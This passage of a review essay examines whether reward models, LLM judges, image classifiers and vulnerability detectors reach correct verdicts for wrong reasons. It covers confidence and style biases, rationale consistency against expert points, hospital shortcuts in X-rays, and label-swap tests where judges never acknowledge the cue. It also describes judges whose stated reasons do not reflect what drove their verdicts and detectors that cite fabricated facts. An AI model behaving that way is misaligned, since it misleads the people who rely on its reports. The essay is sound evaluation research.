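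Removing something from the representation gives more direct evidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied five reward models using answers that differ in one respect, such as whether they begin with "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the average representations of the two kinds of answer gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. Subtracting everything that lies along it,

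h′ = h − (p · h)p

leaves a representation from which the model can compute a new score.

Before this correction, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the expression of doubt. Adding the doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction greatly reduced this preference for confidence. The models still preferred the direct version on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but they now preferred the hedged version on questions they had got wrong. They evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the preference for confidence had hidden. Mukherjee and Sitaram found something similar in LLM judges.

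The method also reduced biases about length and about the position of an answer. It failed on two others, a tendency to favour answers that agree with the user and a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these two are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture. Researchers also have to suspect a cue in advance and build pairs that isolate it, so the method can't identify everything a score responds to.

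Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features without researchers having to guess them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find safety-related features in a reward model and tested them by altering the preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a small number of features.

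Features that distinguish high-reward from low-reward reasoning may not be features of good reasoning, as Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one, and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activity as it processed them. A selected group of features separated the two classes with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation.

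But 99% of the high-reward texts put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section had been closed and whether there was a boxed answer separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between test splits. A classifier that used the words of the text reached 0.75 to 0.83. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. They had also selected the features for how well they separated these same texts, and features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text barely separated them.

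They studied a language model, not a reward model, but the same confound could affect any study that compares high-scoring and low-scoring solutions. Completeness is also an awkward case because an unfinished solution does fail to answer the question, so completeness is a misleading cue only when a finished solution is wrong.

The experiments by Nadaf, by Fein and colleagues and by Nagilla and colleagues did not use solutions with marked errors. They can show that a cue affects a score, or that an apparent sign of good reasoning is something simpler, but not whether the model also detects the error. One way to test this would be to remove the known cue directions and check whether the model still scores flawed solutions differently from repaired copies of them.

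### Matching a judge's reasons to the experts'

Generative reward models write out reasons, so researchers can compare those reasons with an expert's. Wang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the Tips advertisements, turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency.

The researchers started from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English. GPT-5 broke the experts' comments into separate points, dropped vague ones such as "overall poor" and merged duplicates. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. They checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

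A judge then reads both answers, lists its five most important reasons and gives its verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compares the two lists. It gives each expert point a score from 0, if the judge missed it or mentioned it only vaguely, to 1, if the judge made the same point with the same evidence. Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one expert point, so a sweeping complaint can't earn credit for several. Out of all the allowed pairings, the measure uses the one with the highest total. If that total is S for a comparison with H expert points, and there are N comparisons, rationale consistency is

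(1/N) × Σ (S / H).

In one comparison, the experts preferred the second of two stories because of three problems with the first. It confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character, strayed from the prompt, and barely described its setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose the second story. One of its reasons mentioned the dragon by name without explaining the problem, and scored 0.25. Its reasons "better plot" and "more descriptive" scored 0. Its consistency on this item was therefore 0.25/3, or about 8%. An open model from DeepSeek identified all three problems and scored 100%.

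Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them leading models of 2025. Accuracy and consistency generally rose together, but o3-mini was an exception: its verdicts agreed with the experts' about as often as o3's did, while its consistency was almost 50% lower. This held in all four areas. Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well short of it on reasons. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency, or fewer than two of the roughly four expert points in a typical comparison.

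Two checks suggest that the ranking is stable. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the model that compares the lists gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). On 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by different people, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place. The first check is limited because two language models can make the same mistakes about what counts as a match. Agreement with people who had matched the same lists by hand would be better evidence.

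Wang and colleagues describe o3-mini as caught in a "deceptive alignment trap". They cite the AI safety literature on models that scheme, but as with the Tips advertisements, they mean only that the label is right and the reasons are wrong. A judge that gets the right label by habitually picking the longer answer would fit their description.

### What agreement with experts leaves out

Rationale consistency measures recall, the share of the experts' points that the judge also made, so a sound reason that isn't on the list of expert points earns no credit. In one comparison, a user claims that a politician called Geoffrey Hurd admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One expert noted that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 removed this from the list as irrelevant. When GPT-5 later acted as a judge, its reasons included that the weaker answer had turned to Geoffrey Howe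 and overlooked Douglas Hurd. That reason earned no credit, though GPT-5 scored 100% on its other reasons.

False reasons also do little to lower a judge's score. A judge that makes two of the experts' points and invents three false ones scores the same as a judge that makes those two points and adds three sound ones of its own.

It is also hard to say how bad 0.4 is without knowing what a human expert would score. The lists combine comments from several people, who often notice different things. In the Thatcher comparison, the quoted comments from one of the three experts include only one of the three points on the final list, so that expert would have scored about 0.33. Comparing each expert with a list made from the others' comments would show how much room the models have to improve. Scoring a judge's reasons against the list for a different comparison would give a lower baseline, showing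 how high a judge can score with complaints that apply to many answers, such as that an answer ignores part of the request.

These problems affect the absolute scores more than the contrast between o3 and o3-mini, since both were scored against the same lists. But the contrast could arise because o3-mini detects fewer flaws or because it describes them too vaguely to earn credit. The measure also averages over all comparisons, including those with a wrong verdict, so it doesn't show how often a correct verdict came with no valid reason. The two-by-two table described earlier would need that figure for each case.

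Not every expert point supports the verdict, either. One of the four points about the Tips advertisements criticizes the answer the experts preferred. A judge that omits it may have chosen for good reasons and just been less thorough. Rationale consistency therefore comes closer to measuring how completely a judge reviews two answers than how it chooses between them.

The hardest problem is that a judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The judges in this test list their reasons first, so the list can influence the choice, but a model may already favor one answer when it starts writing, as Qwen3-8B seemed to in the study of verifier strictness. A judge could choose by a cue and then list the experts' reasons, or choose for good reasons and list poor ones. The repair test described earlier would help here if researchers repaired the flaw that the judge named. If the judge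 still rejected the answer, and no other serious flaw remained, its stated reason probably did not determine the verdict.

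## Classifiers that give the right label and point to the wrong place

Researchers began comparing the labels classifiers gave with the places they pointed to before automated judges could write down their reasons. Image classifiers did not explain their labels, so researchers had to find out by other means what had produced them.

### X-rays from three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

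A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 (chance is 0.5) on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues then ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. This ranking alone had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

A network could therefore do well by recognizing the hospital. A separate network trained only to do this identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images correctly. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But it didn't need the token, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

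This shows that the cue was available but doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. For better evidence, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain, but the difference between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance.

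The original network's AUROC fell from 0.931 on the combined test set to 0.815 in Indiana because the hospital cue had inflated the first score, not because the network lost skill outside the hospitals it was trained on. Its AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images when each set was tested separately, since knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank two patients from the same one. It performed about as well in Indiana as it did within those hospitals, so it had some real ability to detect pneumonia.

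### Heat maps as evidence

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the grid of features in the network's last image-processing layer. It weights each feature by how strongly a small change in it would alter the score for the chosen label, then adds up the weighted features at each point of the grid. Researchers can compare the hottest areas with a region that a radiologist has outlined. For images, this is the closest equivalent to checking whether a judge named the faulty step.

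As with written solutions, the result depends on how strict the comparison is. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 scans. The maps scored 0.91 on the "pointing game", which measures only whether the hottest point falls inside the outline. Their average overlap with the outlines was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

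In other comparisons, localization accuracy varied by disease. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* (2021) reports a good match with a radiologist's boxes overall, but two of its three networks located nodules rather poorly. In *A Real Time Method for Distinguishing COVID-19 Utilizing 2D-CNN and Transfer Learning* (2023), the maps located bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis poorly.

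*PulmoX-Net* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a network gives right labels for wrong reasons, because clinicians reviewed 100 maps for X-rays that it had classified correctly. They judged that 95 maps matched the expected region at least partly and 9 showed attention to artifacts, such as marks on the image. At least four maps must be in both groups, so attention to an artifact doesn't mean that the network missed the disease.

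There are several reasons not to rely on these maps. They are coarse. The network used by Zech and colleagues produced a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covered a 32-by-32-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Different methods can also disagree about the same classifier. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) applied two methods to a model that detects signs of tuberculosis. They usually highlighted similar areas but sometimes differed in how much they highlighted and how strongly, and the maps alone don't show which is right.

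The way researchers display a map matters too. Zech and colleagues had to subtract the average from each map to make the metal token stand out, because so much of the image helped identify the hospital. The maps showing the token also came from the network that identified hospitals, so they show that a network can learn to use the token, but not that the pneumonia detector did.

A more basic problem is that a heat map shows which part of an image a classifier used, but not what it detected there. If two hospitals process their images differently, the lungs will look slightly different, and a classifier that has learned to recognize the hospital could produce a map centred on the lungs, which a radiologist would accept as correct. Zech and colleagues call such methods "inexact", and they base their case against the pneumonia network on the altered rates of disease, not on the maps.

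### Sentences that share their words

Researchers working with text could test for a shortcut without heat maps by writing examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by checking that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. But the same check would give the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge," which contains the same words but doesn't imply "The actor paid the judge."

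McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Of these, 2,158 pairs supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about words like "not" and keep the overlap rule.

BERT, the best of the four models, scored 84% on the usual test. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on 30,000 new pairs, half of which broke the overlap rule or a narrower version of it. The models were nearly always right when the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

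Scores this far below chance are much more informative than a score near 50% would have been. If the sentences were simply too difficult for the model, it should have made mistakes in both directions. Online workers who took the test did, scoring 75% when the first sentence implied the second and 77% when it did not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

To test whether the training data was at fault, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds as those in the new test and retrained the models. BERT then did very well on the new test, but its score on the usual test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The usual test could barely distinguish a model that followed the overlap rule from one that mostly did not. The same problem arises when two overseers have equal verdict accuracy.

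The extra training didn't remove every shortcut, and BERT seems to have replaced one with another. When the training left out passive sentences that imply their active counterparts, BERT got 0% of those right, probably because the implication failed in every passive example it had seen.

### Blaming the wrong line of code

Software security flaws let researchers check both the label and the location. When developers repair a flaw, their changes show which code was at fault, and the public record often includes the reason. An LLM detector reads a function, labels it vulnerable or safe, and explains its verdict.

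*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a detector as successful on a flawed function only if the verdict is correct and the explanation gives the root cause. In one example, the flaw is a call to strncpy, which copies text and here reads past the end of the memory it should read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to sprintf, which writes formatted text, and described the strncpy call as "good practice".

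Lu and colleagues' main test used 114 flaws whose causes human experts had verified, along with the patched version of each. Ten models judged all 228 versions under two prompts, one of which named the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the known cause. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 of GPT-5's decisions and found that it was wrong in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

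Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% came with incorrect reasoning. But only 51% of verdicts were correct under the basic prompt, and 54% when the prompt named the type of flaw, while random guessing would get 50%. A detector that is mostly guessing will often be right without having found the cause. The 30.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about detectors that choose well and explain badly, because few of these models chose well.

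This is clearest in the smaller models. Under the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the flawed functions but identified the cause in fewer than 10%. At least seven out of eight of its correct flags gave the wrong cause, as expected from a model that flags most of the code it reads. Grok-4 did somewhat better. Under the same prompt, 56% of its verdicts were right, and 30% of those had incorrect reasoning.

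Lu and colleagues sorted the errors into 12 types. One was mistaking a superficial feature of the code for the cause, but the errors don't mainly suggest reliance on surface cues. Two of the more common types were ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing safety check, and misunderstanding the logic within a single function. A detector that makes these two mistakes may be analyzing the code's logic but getting it wrong.

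Lu and colleagues also rewrote 100 small test programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. The models' average F1 score, counting only verdicts with the right cause, fell from 53 to 27 with the basic prompt and from 62 to 48 when the prompt named the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 23 with the basic prompt. The models were sensitive to features unrelated to the flaw. But unused code also makes a program harder to follow, and without scores from human programmers it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from models relying on shortcuts.

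### Checking explanations by rule

The comparison in *Beyond True or False* requires a known cause, but Hu and colleagues, who described the detector misled by an outdated comment, looked for errors that a program can catch without knowing the cause. They had detectors fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the code's pointers and memory operations, traces how each operation changes the memory's state, gives a finding for each type of flaw and ends with a verdict. Memory can be unassigned, allocated or freed, and a use-after-free flaw appears in the trace as an access to freed memory.

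An auditing program then compares the record with the code in eight stages, six of which rely mainly on fixed rules. The rules check, among other things, whether the record includes the memory operations in the code, whether the trace skips any of them, whether each change of state follows from an operation that would cause it, and whether the verdict agrees with the findings. In the example with the outdated comment, the detector recorded that a function named cache_remove had freed the memory. The record fails because the code shows no such operation and because the record omits the two operations that did free memory.

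Hu and colleagues applied these rules to records from six LLMs. Of the records with correct verdicts, 64% failed the check on whether the verdict followed from the rest of the record, and 39% contained an error about the state of the memory. The rates for records with incorrect verdicts were 59% and 39%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were right for the wrong reasons as often as they were wrong.

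Equal rates could have more mundane explanations. If the verdicts were as close to chance as those in the team's smaller audit of 64 pairs, correct and incorrect verdicts would mostly come from the same faulty process, so we would have no reason to expect their rates to differ. Some of the errors may also be clerical, since a detector that analysed the flaw properly but left an irrelevant pointer off its list would still fail one of the checks.

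According to the study's summary, about 60% of correct verdicts in a manual audit came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results use different measures. Of the outside facts that Claude Sonnet 5 cited, such as earlier vulnerabilities, 61% were wrong, and 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model, made claims that readers could not verify from the code.

LLM judges that read the detectors' ordinary explanations missed the error in 87% of the cases where the rules had found one. In one record, a pointer was set to null and used in the next step, but the conclusion was still that the code had no null-pointer errors. The judge called this analysis correct.

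The 87% measures disagreement with the rules, because people had not confirmed the errors. The judges also read free-form explanations while the rules examined structured records, so some of the errors may not have appeared in the text the judges saw. The result also depended heavily on the prompt. When Hu and colleagues told the judges to apply the same eight checks, the judges reported gaps in the trace in 76% to 97% of explanations, compared with 26% for the rules.

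A fairer comparison tested the rules and the judges on the same records, with errors deliberately inserted. For errors in the trace, such as a missing step, the rules caught 59% to 71%, depending on the type of flaw, while GPT-4.1 caught 10% to 44% and Mistral Large caught 94% to 100%. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high rates to a tendency to flag too much, which fits its behaviour on the free-form explanations. When the verdict contradicted the findings, GPT-4.1 caught 86% to 100% of the errors. It apparently had more trouble noticing omissions, as judges of mathematical proofs did with unjustified leaps.

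### The right line without the right verdict

A detector may also locate the faulty line well but be unable to tell whether there is a fault. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) tested a chain of three small models. One labels a function as vulnerable or safe, another identifies the faulty line, and a third writes an explanation.

The second model generates a line of code, but 91% of the lines it generated did not exactly match any line in the function, so a program replaced each one with the most similar real line. After this step, the system chose the correct line 83.8% of the time. Yet when Le and Huynh gave the first model flawed functions and their patched versions, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, regardless of how they had trained it.

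This is the opposite of a localization gap. The model that picks the line doesn't have to determine whether there is a flaw, and it may have learned which kinds of lines are usually at fault. Running it on patched functions would show whether it still picks the same place. The two results come from different models and samples, so they don't measure the abilities of a single detector, but they show why a high localization score alone doesn't prove that a system can detect flaws.

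Giving a model the correct line did not improve its explanations much either. Two raters scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model's explanations of 50 flawed functions. Given only the function, the model averaged 1.40 out of 5 for identifying the root cause. When it was also given the correct line and the type of flaw, it averaged 1.86, and the share of explanations containing unsupported claims fell only from 90% to 87%. A larger model might make better use of the information, but finding the line was not the main obstacle for this one.

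Le and Huynh also trained the first model to name the type of flaw as well as judge whether code was vulnerable. It performed about the same when they shuffled the type labels at random, so any benefit from the extra task doesn't seem to have come from the labels' meaning.

### When the code is incomplete

Some of these failures may result from missing context in the prompt. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies underestimated LLMs by showing them single functions without the code those functions depend on.

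In the main example, the variable that stores a message's length is too small for long messages, so the program reserves too little memory. The patch fixes this by using a larger number type. GPT-4o still flagged the patched function because a helper called erealloc might fail and return nothing. The concern was reasonable, but the helper's code shows that it stops the whole program if it fails. GPT-4o correctly labeled the original function as vulnerable, but for an irrelevant reason. It objected to a different line, which would be dangerous only if the incoming message could be shorter than 12 bytes. Missing information led to both the wrong verdict and the irrelevant reason.

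Li and colleagues tested 13 LLMs on 400 pairs of flawed and patched functions. With the functions alone, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. With the surrounding code and a new scoring method that also took the model's reasons into account, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. When it flagged a function as flawed, it was correct about 80% of the time, and it got both versions right in 37% of pairs.

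The prompts and the scoring changed along with the context. The prompts marked suspicious statements, which the researchers had chosen using the known flaw, and told the models to analyze only those. Under the new scoring, a model that flagged a patched function for an unrelated reason was not immediately marked wrong. It was told to ignore that reason and try again, up to four times. Li and colleagues compare the 37% with the 25% that a coin toss would achieve on two simple verdicts, but that baseline doesn't apply to a test that requires the right cause for the vulnerable function and allows several attempts on the patched one.

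Lu and colleagues' results suggest that context alone is not enough. When they also gave the models the surrounding code, including functions up to three calls away, the verdicts were still close to chance. But context does seem to help. In a small exploratory test by the same team, Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that could search the rest of the program, had F1 scores of 78 and 81 for verdicts with the right cause.

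DeepSeek-R1 missed about half of the flaws even under the more generous conditions. The models also did worse on rarer types of flaw. The best F1 score was 0.40 for incorrect comparisons and about 0.70 for common flaws such as reading outside the allowed memory.

Longer reasoning sometimes made verdicts worse. Li and colleagues examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 had wrongly flagged and its non-reasoning counterpart had cleared. DeepSeek-R1 missed the patch in only two of them. In the other 19, it identified the patch but judged it insufficient, and in six of those it had reached the right answer and then reversed it. A detector can therefore locate the relevant code and still give the wrong verdict on the patched version.

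### What a patched twin adds

Many flawed programs have a nearly identical version with the flaw removed, an advantage that is hard to find outside code. For example, there is no second X-ray of a pneumonia patient, taken on the same day with the same machine, without the pneumonia. The clean medical notes described earlier are similar, but software developers produce patched versions as part of their normal work. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs of flawed and patched code from 364 projects.

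The twin keeps most of the features that might serve as cues, including the names, the comments and the general style. A detector that relies on these features should give both versions the same label. If it flags a share a of flawed functions and a share b of their twins, its accuracy is

1/2 + (a − b)/2

so flagging more code doesn't help unless it raises a more than b. Hu and colleagues found that models flagged 75% of functions that failed to release a resource but also 73% of the safe ones, giving an accuracy of about 51%. On pairs, these rates would mean that the models got both versions right somewhere between 2% and 27% of the time.

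The explanations also changed too little between versions. In about half of all pairs, the records for the two versions failed the same check on the verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of one function from the Linux kernel and cited a published vulnerability that involved a different kind of flaw. The model may have used the function's identity as a cue, recalling that the function had once been unsafe.

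The test is stricter when models must also identify the cause. In the main test by Lu and colleagues, even the best models judged both versions correctly, with suitable reasoning, in fewer than 30% of pairs. They take this to mean that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. But the 70% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never found the flaw, so the failure rate among flaws it did find could be much lower.

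A detector may be right to flag a patched function, because the function may contain another, unrepaired flaw. Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore both check the detector's reason before counting a false alarm. A detector can also pass the test through a shortcut. Many patches add a visible safety check, and a detector that treats such checks as a sign of safe code would change its verdict without working out whether the check prevents the problem. To rule this out, researchers could add a similar check that leaves the flaw in place and see whether the detector still flags the function.

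## Experiments that change the cues or the flaws

When a judge tends to reject proofs whose writers admit doubt, the cause may be the admission or errors that come with it. An experiment can separate the two by editing one and leaving the other unchanged, which an annotated benchmark can't do. If deleting the admission turns a rejection into an acceptance, and the judge gives the same verdict each time it reads the same text, then the deletion caused the change.

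### Two edits, four versions

The simplest complete experiment uses four versions of each solution. Two contain the flaw and two have it repaired, and in each pair, one version has the cue. Patched code pairs provide only two of the four versions, because they change the flaw but not the cues.

Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of sound solutions that the judge accepts with and without the cue, and e₁ and e₀ the same shares for solutions with the error. Flaw sensitivity is the average rise in acceptance when researchers repair the flaw:

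½[(s₁ − e₁) + (s₀ − e₀)]

Cue sensitivity is the average rise when they add the cue:

½[(s₁ − s₀) + (e₁ − e₀)]

In this invented example, the cue is a confident tone. The first four rows give the percentage of solutions each judge accepts.

| | Judge that follows flaws | Judge that follows cues |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, confident | 90 | 90 |
| Sound, plain | 85 | 20 |
| Flawed, confident | 20 | 85 |
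| Flawed, plain | 15 | 15 |
| Flaw sensitivity | 70 | 5 |
| Cue sensitivity | 5 | 70 |

On a test where every sound solution has a confident tone and every flawed one has a plain tone, both judges are right 87.5% of the time. When the tones are swapped, the first judge is still right 82.5% of the time, but the second is right only 17.5% of the time. This design directly measures such drops, which the guessing model made predictions about.

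The averages can hide cases where a cue makes a judge worse at detecting flaws. Suppose a third judge accepts 85% of sound solutions and 15% of flawed ones when the tone is plain, but 90% and 80% when the tone is confident. Its flaw sensitivity is 40, the average of 70 without the cue and 10 with it. This judge can detect errors in plain solutions, but a confident tone seems to prevent it from doing so. It is therefore best to publish all four rates.

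### Labels on unchanged answers

Most experiments with LLM judges have changed only the cue. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers, each with a sentence about its origin. The sentence might date the answer to 2025 or 1950, or attribute it to a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two sentences and had the models judge the pair again. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a set of Reddit users' answers to factual questions, and 100 from LitBench, a set of short stories.

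They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate the net difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under one labeling and how often it does under the other. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and the other old, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed, a shift of 30 points. The cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the judge's explanations that cite the label as a reason, was zero in every condition.

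The same recency labels shifted Gemini's verdicts by 16 points on ELI5. On the stories, they shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Gemini's shift on the stories could be chance. With 100 pairs, it could mean that only four verdicts changed, all toward the newer story, and four coin tosses land the same way one time in eight. If more than four changed, some moved toward the older story, and the evidence that Gemini prefers newer stories is even weaker. GPT-4o's 16-point shift is much harder to explain by chance. Gemini was swayed more than GPT-4o when one story was labeled as written by a human and the other by an LLM. Those labels shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22 points and GPT-4o's by 16.

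In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of their results on the stories. Each cell shows the net shift, in percentage points, toward the first label in the column heading, followed by the percentage of explanations that acknowledged the label.

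| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

GPT-4o's recency shifts are the same in both papers, so they should count as one result rather than a replication. The gender labels produced shifts between about −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise and is another reason not to read much into Gemini's 4 points.

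Some of these labels could be reasonable evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be right. But a story's date has little to do with its quality, and Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories still shifted by 71 points.

Neither study changed the quality of the answers, so they measured how strongly the judges respond to cues but not to flaws. If many of the pairs were nearly tied, a label could decide many of them without being strong enough to make a judge prefer an answer with a serious error. Adding a clear factual mistake to one answer in each pair and swapping the labels again would show whether a label can outweigh such an error.

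### What silence about a cue proves

A judge's failure to mention a label matters only if the label affected its verdict. In GPT-4o's recency test on ELI5, a net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts depended on the labels, yet none of the explanations mentioned them.

For the other pairs, silence may be right, because a judge that ignores a label has no reason to mention it. *The Silent Judge* describes the ideal as a low shift rate with a high acknowledgment rate, but that standard would penalize a judge for leaving out an irrelevant fact. Calculating the acknowledgment rate only for the verdicts that flipped would make more sense.

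A judge that doesn't mention a label may still give accurate reasons, because a label can tip a close decision that also rests on other grounds. Nor is the judge necessarily hiding the label's influence. The prompt asked for the choice first and a brief reason second, so the judge had little room to explain a choice it had already made. It may also have been unable to tell what had influenced it.

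A judge's mention of a cue is about as hard to interpret. On ELI5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. They mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, but their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. On the stories, they almost never mentioned the dates, yet their verdicts shifted by close to 30 points.

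A judge that names a real error may still have chosen by the label and found the error afterwards. Swapping the labels would show that the error had not decided the verdict, because the judge would then choose the other answer.

### The same content in different styles

Reward models that return only a score give no explanation that could mention a cue, but researchers can still vary an answer's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66, so the cue changed the score 19 times as much as the flaw did. The example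 covers three of the four versions in the two-by-two design.

The benchmark applies this idea to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine accuracy figures, which Liu and colleagues average into three scores. "Easy" covers comparisons where the good answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" those where the styles match, and "hard" those where the bad answer is more elaborate. The normal score reflects how well a model detects the flaw without help from style, and the difference between easy and hard reflects how much style affects its choices.

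When the benchmark appeared, even leading reward models averaged about 70%, and one of the best scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons. A score below 50% means the model chose the more elaborate answer despite its error more than half the time.

Scores have since risen considerably. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model that returns only a score, and 91.5 for its own system, which uses a 27-billion-parameter model to write out an evaluation. The highest scores for any one model in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) are 97.6 on easy, 96.9 on normal and 93.5 on hard, so a misleading style lowers that model's score by only about four points.

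Writing out reasons does not by itself keep a judge from being swayed by style. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared generative reward models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their average scores on *RM-Bench* ranged from 66.2 to 76.1, far below the score of the Skywork model of about the same size. The Skywork developers had selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, so the difference may come from the data rather than the kind of output.

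Wang, Donoway and Murfet also show that reducing cue sensitivity does not always improve flaw detection. They trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and estimated how each training pair affected the benchmark's easy and hard scores. They then retrained it with the pairs weighted to lower the easy score and raise the hard score.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
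| Reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The difference between the easy and hard scores fell from 45 points to 17, while the normal score hardly changed. The second model relied much less on style but was no better at telling good content from bad. Someone who looked only at the hard score would probably have concluded that the model had become better at finding errors. The researchers chose the weights using the same benchmark they used to measure the result, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests of style.

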